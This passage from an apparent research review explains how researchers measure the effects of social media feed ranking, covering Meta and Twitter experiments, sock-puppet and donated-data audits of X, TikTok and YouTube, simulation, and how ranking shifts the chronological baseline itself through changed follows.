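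Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of data from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency changes may therefore explain much of the difference the experiment found between the feeds. Untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the same gap as the 68.8 percent increase in the table, but calculated relative to the chronological feed.

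As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent throughout the experiment, its share of the ranked feed would have been about 3.4 percent without them, instead of 2.6. The chronological feed had about 4.4 percent, so the ranked feed would have contained 22 percent less than the chronological feed, roughly half the published gap. The correction should be smaller if most of the changes came after the election, which was 40 days into the three-month experiment. On these numbers, Facebook's ordinary ranking still reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the published gap.

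The calculation depends on the 24 percent figure, which has weaknesses that Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of an untrustworthy source differs from the one in the experiment, and they cannot separate a change in ranking from a change in what people were posting with their data. If election rumors surged in those weeks, the figure underestimates the effect of the emergency changes. Data from the experiment itself would be a better test. If the gap between the feeds was already as wide in October as it was in December, measures Meta took after the election cannot have caused it.

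*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. The original researchers responded in an accompanying letter, Courthouse News reported. Their 2023 paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is fair for other platforms and years, but it would not have told readers that the system had changed during the study.

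Meta's main defense of the project's independence had come a year earlier, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), where the company said that neither it nor its researchers had the authority to restrict the findings, favorable or not. The promise covers what the academics could publish but not what Meta could do to the feed while they were collecting data.

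Bagchi and colleagues see a more general problem, which is that a company could improve its feed while it knows it is being studied. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust them to suit the results, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of improving its feed for the study, and the election gave it another obvious reason to change the ranking. They ask platforms to disclose major ranking changes consistently. A permanent control group would also help, because a sudden shift in the gap between the feeds would show roughly when the ranking had changed.

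### Who runs the comparison

The outside academics in the Meta project had considerable formal power. Meta could reject their study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. But the company funded the work and supplied 12 of the paper's co-authors, as University College Dublin notes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the same project, reports that Meta and the survey organization NORC collected the data and that Meta wrote the code that first processed the platform's records. The outside researchers reviewed and approved that code.

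Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. According to Iyer, he also concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. These judgments can both be true because the academics could check the analysis of the questions they asked, but depended on Meta for much of what they knew about other questions they might have asked.

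Twitter's study had fewer outside safeguards. Its authors were company researchers and a paid consultant, and Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper. The company could have refused to publish it, although Huszár and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it had never refused any paper. They recorded hypotheses about abuse, polarization and misinformation in advance, but only in a private document. In June 2020 they prioritized political content because better outside data existed for it. Twitter deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but readers still cannot tell what a similar study of abuse or misinformation would have found.

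Companies may also run such tests without disclosing them. Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) used leaked documents to reveal a February 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05 percent of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main results. People reacted to posts less, hid 50 percent more of them, and spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting. They saw more ads as they scrolled, so Facebook earned more from them.

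Those users also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on one. Facebook normally pushed such posts far down the feed. Turning off its ranker therefore exposed posts that Facebook had let into the candidate pool on the assumption that the ranker would rank them low, whereas Twitter's control group had a feed of followed accounts. The test shows that "no algorithm" can mean different baselines, but it provides little evidence of how people would respond to a feed designed to be chronological.

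The result for scrolling also seems to conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which people with a chronological feed spent less time on the platform. The feeds were different, and the tests may have differed in length. Techdirt suggests that annoyed users might eventually leave, which would reverse the gain in revenue. An outsider with access to the 2018 data could have checked whether the effect was already fading.

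### Older systems and present access

These results all describe ranking systems that the companies have since changed. Twitter's figures date from 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company and before X built a ranker based on Grok. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from organizations such as Walmart, the NFL and Netflix, whose posts a change aimed at news should not affect. It finds that news became less visible on Facebook after the election study ended, so the 2020 figures for political and untrustworthy content are not reliable estimates for Facebook today.

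Huszár and colleagues show that Twitter still had its control group in 2020, but they provide no evidence that X has kept it. Neither company's arrangement let outsiders consult a control group whenever they wished. Twitter offered to share data from its study on request, and Meta's academic partners studied one election. In May 2025 Iyer counted six papers from the Meta project, with more to come, but papers about the 2020 election cannot show what the current ranker does.

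Other data sources have also shrunk. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Facebook link data they used had not been updated since 2022, and that X and Reddit had become less transparent. Gauthier and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment on X without the company's help, partly to avoid the concerns that come with partnering with a platform.

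## Auditing feeds from outside the platform

Researchers who work without a company's help can't assign new users to a feed. They have to build a baseline from volunteers' screens, accounts they open themselves, records that users hand over, or public traces of what people shared. Each source gives a different point of comparison, so researchers who use different sources answer different questions, even when they study the same platform.

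### Capturing both timelines from real users

Outside the platform, the closest equivalent to a control group is a copy of the same person's ranked and chronological feeds, taken at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected such pairs from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of the ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API, which lets software request data, to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

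The ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Participants said they felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

The survey also covered what people wanted to see. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political tweets chosen by ranking lower than political tweets in date order (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had shown that ranking increased the time people spent on the service, so for political content, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

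Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked timeline, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranker had already selected, so a platform with a larger pool might get a different result.

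This design measures a feed at one moment. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed people on X for three weeks in late 2023. Their extension recorded normal use for the first week. In the second, it restricted each participant to either the ranked or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other. The analysis covers 243 people and 846,494 tweets.

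News links made up 3.26 percent of tweets in the chronological condition and 0.94 percent in the ranked one. People loaded about 700 more tweets in their ranked week but saw about 30 fewer with news links. The news sources in the ranked week were less extreme and less closely matched to the participant's politics. These differences were small, with a gap in extremity of 1.2 points on a bias scale from 0 to 42. Wang and colleagues also describe the ranked news as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

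The two studies' results seem to conflict, possibly because they measured partisanship differently. Milli and colleagues, who found that ranking made the feed more partisan, had readers judge every tweet. Wang and colleagues scored only links to news sites, using ratings of the outlets. A ranker that replaced links to partisan newspapers with angry posts containing no links would produce both results. X's ranking may also have changed between February and the end of the year.

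Satisfaction with X fell in both experimental weeks, when participants were forced into one feed. They probably disliked losing the choice, since 43 percent had used both timelines during the first week. The extension also recorded tweets on profile pages and elsewhere on the site, which had supplied two-thirds of what people saw in the first week. Wang and colleagues kept these tweets because a feed can influence where people go next. Their results therefore describe a week of using X with one timeline, while those of Milli and colleagues describe the top of the timeline.

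Neither study recorded what participants read on their phones. The studies' chronological baselines may also reflect earlier recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues found this effect in a field experiment on X that also captured both timelines.

### Fresh accounts on X

A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, so it can't serve as a baseline for posts from strangers. Those posts make up about half of X's "For You" feed. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, studied them with 120 sock-puppet accounts, which researchers create and run to record what a system shows a user with chosen traits.

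The accounts fell into four groups of 30. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets and four politicians or party accounts from their side. Balanced accounts followed outlets near the center and candidates from both parties, and neutral accounts followed nobody. A program collected each account's feed four times a day from early October to November 19, 2024, two weeks after the presidential election. It gathered 9.79 million tweets and never liked, clicked or replied to anything.

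The balanced accounts served as the baseline. For every author who appeared in the feeds, Ye and colleagues counted appearances per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to those near the top of the feed. They adapted Huszár and colleagues' amplification formula to compare each author's average weighted count in the partisan feeds with the average in the balanced ones. Among the 50 authors shown most often to each partisan group, left-leaning accounts saw their side's amplified authors about 37 percent more than the baseline, and right-leaning accounts saw theirs about 30 percent more. Both groups saw less of prominent voices from the other side.

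These figures are conservative because the formula adds 1 to each count. An author whose count doubles from 1 to 2, for example, scores only 50 percent. More fundamentally, the comparison is limited because both sides come from ranked feeds. The ratio measures how X responds to the accounts a user follows, so an author whom X pushed equally into every feed would score zero.

The neutral accounts were meant to reveal such defaults. Right-leaning authors received 30 percent of the weighted exposure that went to the 20 authors recommended most to these accounts, and left-leaning authors received 13 percent. This is good evidence of what a new user would have seen during that campaign, but weaker evidence that the ranker favored the right, because Ye and colleagues had no baseline for how many popular posts each side was producing. X also made every new account choose at least three interests,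 so even the neutral accounts gave it some information for personalization, although the researchers picked the interests at random.

### Subtracting a baseline rate on TikTok

TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom a user follows, so auditors often use other accounts as the baseline. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok targets advertising at minors according to their interests. EU law forbids this for ads that companies buy from the platform, but the ban does not cover posts for which a brand pays the creator directly or in which a brand promotes itself.

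The audit ran in December 2025 using German IP addresses. It used three pairs of accounts, each with one account registered to a 16- or 17-year-old and one to a 20- or 21-year-old. Both accounts in a pair were assigned the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. On the first day, each account searched for its topic, watched matching videos to the end, and liked and bookmarked them. It then used the feed for an hour a day for ten days, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. A language model identified the matching videos, and another model later sorted the recorded videos by type of advertising and topic. The six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising.

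An account interested in beauty might see many beauty ads simply because TikTok is full of them. Solarova and colleagues allow for this by subtraction:

profiling effect = personalization rate − baseline rate

The personalization rate is the share of an account's ads that match its interest. The baseline rate is the share of ads on that same topic among all ads shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. "Creator ads" in the table are promotional posts that nobody paid TikTok to distribute, whether or not the creator labeled them.

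| Account | Type of ad | Matching ads | Baseline | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | Creator | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 | +86.3 |
| Fitness, minor | Creator | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 | +83.7 |
| Gaming, minor | Creator | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 | +93.2 |
| Beauty, minor | Bought from TikTok | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | −23.8 |
| Gaming, minor | Bought from TikTok | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | +33.3 |
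| Fitness, adult | Bought from TikTok | 58 of 301 | 19 of 214 | +10.4 |

The results for creator ads are too large for chance or labeling errors to explain. But the recommender may not distinguish unlabeled sponsored posts from other videos. Repeating the subtraction for ordinary videos would show whether TikTok matches commercial posts to minors' interests more closely than it matches other videos.

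Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on targeting minors with the ads it sells. That finding rests on 28 ads across three accounts, one of which received none. The effects for the other two point in opposite directions, and the positive one is statistically significant by the usual test. The minors' accounts clearly received few such ads, too few to tell whether TikTok had targeted those accounts.

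The audit originally included a fourth pair of accounts, focused on politics. Their feeds filled with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor human reviewers could classify well, so the researchers dropped the pair.

### Copying a real person's history on YouTube

Sock puppets usually have simple, invented habits. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) instead gave their bots the viewing histories of real people, drawn from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022.

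1. The researchers picked 125 stretches of viewing, each 120 videos long. Of these, 32 came from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right.
2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of a stretch, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
3. A control bot then watched the 60 videos that the real person had gone on to watch.
4. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.
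5. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted the score of the rule-following bot from that of the control bot.

A positive gap means the real person watched more right-wing videos than someone who left every choice to YouTube. The gaps were small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in their viewing history. In a statistical model, each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Scores typically vary by 0.08, so ten more such videos would widen the gap by about a third of that variation. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

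In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The method suits testing whether YouTube leads people further than they choose to go. It can't show what they would watch on a YouTube without recommendations, because recommendations helped to create the recorded histories. If someone scans 20 suggestions and clicks on the most partisan, the study counts that click as the person's preference, although YouTube supplied the option. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and ran in early 2023, after the real viewing had ended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce borderline content.

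### How the baseline can reverse the verdict

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that YouTube steers users, especially those on the right, toward ideologically biased and increasingly radical content. They trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each one watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded what YouTube recommended to each puppet, using the centrist puppets as the baseline.

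Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, as Haroon and colleagues' figures show. They scored videos from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The median homepage recommendation was +0.29 for the right-wing puppets and −0.04 for the centrist ones, so by this comparison YouTube had moved the right-wing homepage 0.33 points to the right. But the right-wing puppets had watched only videos that scored +0.6 or higher. Compared with what they had watched, their median recommendation was at least 0.31 points to the left.

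Whether the same homepage looks biased or moderating therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' control bot, which continues with a real person's choices, gives a comparison much like the one with the puppets' own viewing. The centrist baseline is better for checking whether left and right receive different pictures of the news, but it is the wrong one for testing whether YouTube makes partisans more extreme.

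Other differences between the studies remain. Haroon and colleagues had their puppets follow 20 recommendations in a row. The average score of the right-wing videos that right-wing puppets received rose from +0.78 to +0.83, a small drift that a new baseline would not remove. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no meaningful drift along their bots' paths. These bots were logged in and had realistic histories, while Haroon and colleagues' puppets were logged out and had watched only political channels.

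A similar mismatch may explain why two studies of X disagree. Ye and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from those of Wang and colleagues because X's algorithm may have changed. That is possible, but both findings could also be correct, because a conservative's ranked feed can be further right than a centrist's and still more moderate than the same conservative's chronological feed.

### Donated viewing records

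Bots show how a system responds to behavior that researchers choose. To study what real users receive over months of ordinary use, researchers can use records donated by those users. People in the EU have a legal right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analyzed records donated by 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views. The records listed what each person had watched, liked and searched for, and whom they followed. They identified videos only by number, so the researchers had to get the descriptions from TikTok separately. Descriptions were unavailable for about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos because the videos had been deleted or the accounts made private.

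Donated records contain no second feed for comparison, so Vombatkere and colleagues infer personalization from the order of events. They label a video "exploit" if it connects to something the user did earlier, such as liking a recent video with the same hashtag. Otherwise, they label it "explore," meaning that TikTok may have been testing a new topic. They also check whether a video would have received the same label in other people's histories, since a video that fits almost anyone's history is weak evidence of personalization. Their baselines are randomized data and five bots with fixed habits, one of which skipped every video.

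By this measure, TikTok drew on users' interests in 30 to 50 percent of the first thousand videos it showed them. The figure depends heavily on hashtags, so it will be too high if popular tags link unrelated videos, and too low if TikTok matches videos on features that hashtags don't capture. Donated data is therefore best for describing what people received. It gives weaker evidence of why they received it, and it can't show what they would have seen in a different feed.

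### Simulating a chronological feed

The methods described so far test one account at a time, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates what would happen if many people switched to a chronological feed together. Its data are retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. After filtering, each month includes 75 to 90 of these politicians and outlets and 7,393 to 9,432 regular users.

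The model predicts how often a user will retweet an account by multiplying three quantities: the number of posts the user sees, the share that come from that account, and the chance that the user retweets one of them. None of these is directly visible in the data, so the researchers estimate them from the previous month's retweets and from how much each account posts, using six adjustable parameters. To simulate a chronological feed, they change only the share, so that each user sees posts only from accounts they retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts post.

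Suppose a newspaper posts 300 times a month and a politician posts 100 times. A user sees 100 of these posts, and retweets 1 percent of those from the newspaper and 10 percent of those from the politician. Date order gives the newspaper 75 views and the politician 25, which leads to 0.75 + 2.5 = 3.25 retweets. A ranker that split the views equally would produce 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Date order produces fewer retweets here because most of the views go to the account the user seldom retweets.

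In the full simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although retweets rose in about a third of months. Each user spread their attention over the equivalent of about one more leading account. The accounts' audiences also overlapped more, which the researchers interpret as less segregation. When only a random 10 percent of users switched, segregation still fell in 86 percent of runs.

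These results depend on a model with no data on what anyone saw. The monthly correlations between its simulated values and the real ones are 0.86 for engagement and 0.85 for diversity of attention, but only 0.61 for segregation. The model infers who follows an account from the previous month's retweets, so the baseline omits people who read without retweeting. It also holds the accounts' posts fixed, although politicians might write differently for readers with chronological feeds. The simulation is useful for choosing which network-wide effects to test, but it can't replace a test.

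### Realism, cost and exposure to platform changes

| Method | Realism | Scale in these studies | Main costs | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired capture | High, but limited to volunteers on computers | 243 and 806 people | Recruiting and paying participants | Loss of data access; changes to the chronological tab |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Low; simple, invented habits | 6 accounts on TikTok, 120 on X, 100,000 puppets on YouTube | Programming, computing and supervision | Bans; page redesigns; ignored clicks |
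| Counterfactual bots | Fairly high; real histories replayed quickly | 125 histories in the main experiment | Access to a viewing panel; more than 150 Google accounts | The same problems as sock puppets; outdated histories |
| Donated records | High, but no alternative feed | 347 people | Recruitment and privacy protection | Changes to the records; deleted videos |
| Simulation | Low for individuals; covers a whole network | Up to 9,432 users a month | Collecting years of data; model fitting | Loss of data access; sudden events |

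Platform changes have already affected some of these designs. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter's API no longer offers the functions that made it possible to audit its recommendations, and researchers have turned to sock-puppet accounts. An extension like Wang and colleagues' could still switch people between X's two tabs, but it would now also have to sort the "Following" tab by date.

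In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier bot audits, including part of Vombatkere and colleagues' work. This took about nine person-months over five months. They had to rewrite the software because TikTok's web pages had changed, and find ways to handle livestreams, ads and hidden restrictions on their accounts. The earlier audits had found that following and liking influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. They also found that measuring personalization differently could change the findings completely.

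When Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data from TikTok, they found signs that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some tests. This could explain results that might otherwise suggest TikTok had changed its recommender. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for accounts that were not bots. An auditor who records only a bot's clicks could mistake the effects of a broken button for evidence about personalization, so it is worth requesting the bot's data before interpreting the feed.

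## How ranking changes the chronological feed itself

Ranking can change whom people follow, which in turn changes the chronological feed that auditors use as a baseline. This is baseline drift, a change in the baseline caused by the system being audited. The best evidence comes from a field experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran on X in the summer of 2023.

### Switching ranking on and off

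The survey company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned each person to either the ranked or the chronological feed. They paid participants $2.50 to keep that setting and return for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 people completed both surveys.

Because 76 percent of participants already used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one, the design contains two experiments. It measures the effect of turning ranking on for people who started on the chronological feed and of turning it off for those who started on the ranked feed. The Meta study of the 2020 election, which had null results on attitudes, tested only the effect of turning ranking off.

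Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model then classified the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Content | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
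| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The largest change was a drop in news, and posts from entertainers and activists took up most of the freed space. The shift toward conservative posts was smaller. They rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political content that Democrats saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent of what Republicans and independents saw.

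The next table shows how attitudes changed. The first three columns of figures cover people who started on the chronological feed, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column covers people who started on the ranked feed.

| Attitude | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
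| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

Switching ranking on moved all three attitudes in a conservative direction, and switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so the estimates for switching off are more precise. Their p-values imply margins of error of two to three points, narrow enough to rule out a reversal as large as the estimated effects of switching on.

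On any single question, the difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, while switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

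Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The shifts in opinion seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### The change in the chronological feeds

The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts at the end of the experiment. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists, and there was no significant change in follows of liberal accounts or news outlets.

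Both the ranking and users' own choices contributed to that pattern. The ranked feed contained more posts from activists on both sides, with liberal activists rising from 12.9 to 16.1 percent of posts and conservative activists from 8.4 to 11.0 percent, but users chose which of these activists to follow.

Gauthier and colleagues then compared what the two groups saw, or would have seen, in date order. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in those of people who had not, a 60 percent increase from a starting share of about 15 percent. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference. People who switched ranking off kept the accounts they already followed, and their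 chronological feeds did not change significantly in these respects.

The drift is larger than the gap an ordinary audit would find. When the extension captured both feeds at once, the share of conservative posts was only 2.5 points higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts conservative posts and the other counts posts from conservative accounts. But most of the people in that comparison had used the ranked feed before the study, so their chronological feeds may already have drifted toward it.

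The 9.0-point estimate is good evidence that drift occurred, but its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5, so the exact size is uncertain. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and if they resembled the full sample, about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

### Limits of the experiment

Participants had chosen their original feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also differ in ways the surveys missed. For instance, people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them might react more strongly to one. The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could therefore come partly from differences between the groups rather than from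 lasting changes to their feeds. The 9.0-point drift doesn't have this problem because it compares randomly assigned people who all started on the chronological feed.

Most of the evidence that people kept to their assigned feed is self-reported. About 85 percent said they did so always or most of the time. The extension confirmed the assigned setting for 89 percent of the people who ran it, but it checked the setting only at the moment of capture.

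The results also describe one platform in one summer. Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promoted engaging content, which happened to be more conservative at the time, and that the same design could favor other politics elsewhere. X has also kept changing its ranking. In July 2026 it began to favor posts from mutual followers, according to *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). The size and direction of the drift in 2023 are therefore poor guides to X today, but the mechanism could operate wherever people can follow accounts that a ranker shows them.

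### How drift distorts a comparison

An invented example shows how much drift can hide. Suppose that conservative posts make up 15 percent of a user's chronological feed. She moves to the ranked feed, and a few months later they make up 27 percent of it. In the meantime she has followed several accounts that the ranker showed her, so her chronological feed is now at 24 percent. An auditor who compares the two feeds that day finds a gap of 3 points. If nothing else would have changed her chronological feed, the true effect of ranking is 12 points:

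total effect = gap + drift = (27 − 24) + (24 − 15) = 12

The error carries over to other measures. Measured as a ratio, the ranked feed's amplification of conservative posts appears to be 12.5 percent (27/24), when the true figure is 80 percent (27/15). In the formal audit that Cen and colleagues propose, with 100 posts and a 5 percent error rate, a platform fails if its statistic exceeds 0.077. The platform would pass against the drifted baseline, with a statistic of 0.005, but fail against the original baseline, with a statistic of 0.11.

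Drift can also create a gap between the two feeds when ranking hasn't changed what the user sees. Suppose news makes up 20 percent of both feeds, and ranking then leads the user to follow a few sports accounts that post all day. News might fall to 10 percent of the chronological feed and stay at 20 percent of the ranked one. The auditor would report that ranking doubles the share of news, although the share in the ranked feed hasn't changed.

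A platform may also appear to improve across repeated audits, because the gap between its ranked and chronological feeds shrinks as a user follows more of what the ranker shows.

Not every such follow is a distortion, since people are often glad to find a new account. Cen and colleagues distinguish material a user has consented to from material the platform injects. This distinction is helpful here, but it depends on timing. A suggested post counts as injected, but if the user then follows its author, the author's next post counts as consented. An audit based on consent therefore leaves out any influence ranking had on the decision to follow. That may be acceptable if the aim is to respect users' choices, but it is a serious omission when measuring ranking's effects.

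### Account suggestions

Platforms also influence follow lists directly by suggesting accounts. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) audited Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature during the 2022 midterm elections. They created 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed Twitter's suggestions twice a day, while the other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. Each account stopped when it followed as many others as a typical real follower of the same candidate. The researchers also examined the follow lists of 928 real followers of the candidates.

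| Source of the follow list | Right-leaning accounts, Republican start | Left-leaning accounts, Democratic start |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 19.6% | 40.5% |
| Contacts' retweets | 78.9% | 51.2% |
| Real followers | 42.5% | 46.7% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided lists, and accounts that began with a Republican changed most. For accounts that followed the suggestions, misleading claims about the election made up 0.21 percent of the tweets they could have seen, compared with 0.74 percent for accounts that followed retweets and 0.62 percent for the real followers.

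Drift has no fixed political direction. In this audit, suggestions pulled Republican accounts away from their own side, while in the experiment on X, ranking led people to follow more conservative activists. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different features and periods, and Twitter changed hands during the audit.

The audit used only 20 accounts, one of which Twitter suspended. The first few follows may have determined which users an account ended up following. Two accounts that began by following a Republican eventually followed more left-leaning than right-leaning users. The accounts also never liked or posted anything, so Twitter had little to learn from except their follows.

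Twitter also influenced both comparison groups. The company had suggested accounts to its users since 2010, so the real followers' lists probably included some of those suggestions. The contacts whose retweets guided the other accounts may have found those tweets in their own ranked feeds.

### Training on behavior that the system shaped

A ranker learns from clicks and likes, but people can click only on what they see, and the ranker decides much of that. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked. The same item counted 57 percent as much in second place as in first, and 16 percent as much in tenth.

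When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity their tastes justified. When the recommenders retrained at every step on choices they had influenced, users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and users were no more satisfied. A list of the most popular items had the strongest effect across the whole community.

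The finding for users with similar tastes depends on how researchers pair the users. Chaney and colleagues measured similarity between users whom the recommender classed as similar. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and changed one line of code to pair users by their true tastes instead. Two of the recommenders then made users less alike than ideal recommendations would have. The result for popularity looks more robust, because Chaney and colleagues also found it when they paired users at random.

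A chronological feed doesn't learn from clicks, so training cannot alter it directly. Training can alter baselines that do learn, such as an older ranker or one that ignores the user's identity. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term "symbiosis bias" for the bias that arises when two recommenders in an experiment learn from each other's users. They looked for it in a test that assigned whole countries to an old or a new recommender on a large commercial system. The new one boosted recently published items. In countries that kept the old one, people engaged more with the boosted items if their tastes had overlapped with those of people in countries that got the new one. The old recommender had apparently learned from the new one's users.

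Training each recommender only on its own users' data would avoid contamination, but Brennan and colleagues warn that recommenders get worse with less data, and that the smaller group's recommender may suffer more. A platform that keeps 1 percent of its users on a learned baseline would therefore have to choose between a contaminated baseline and a poorly trained one. A chronological control group avoids this choice, which is a good reason to prefer it.

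### Writing for the algorithm

Ranking may also change what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards certain messages and posters learn what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Munger makes a similar argument about media companies. There is some evidence that ranking creates this incentive. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), a study of 715 American users found that X's algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger, and that replies especially increase their visibility.

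It is harder to show that posters respond to the incentive, or by how much. Comparing a user's ranked and chronological feeds can't answer this, because any change in what people write affects both.

### The biases of simple rules

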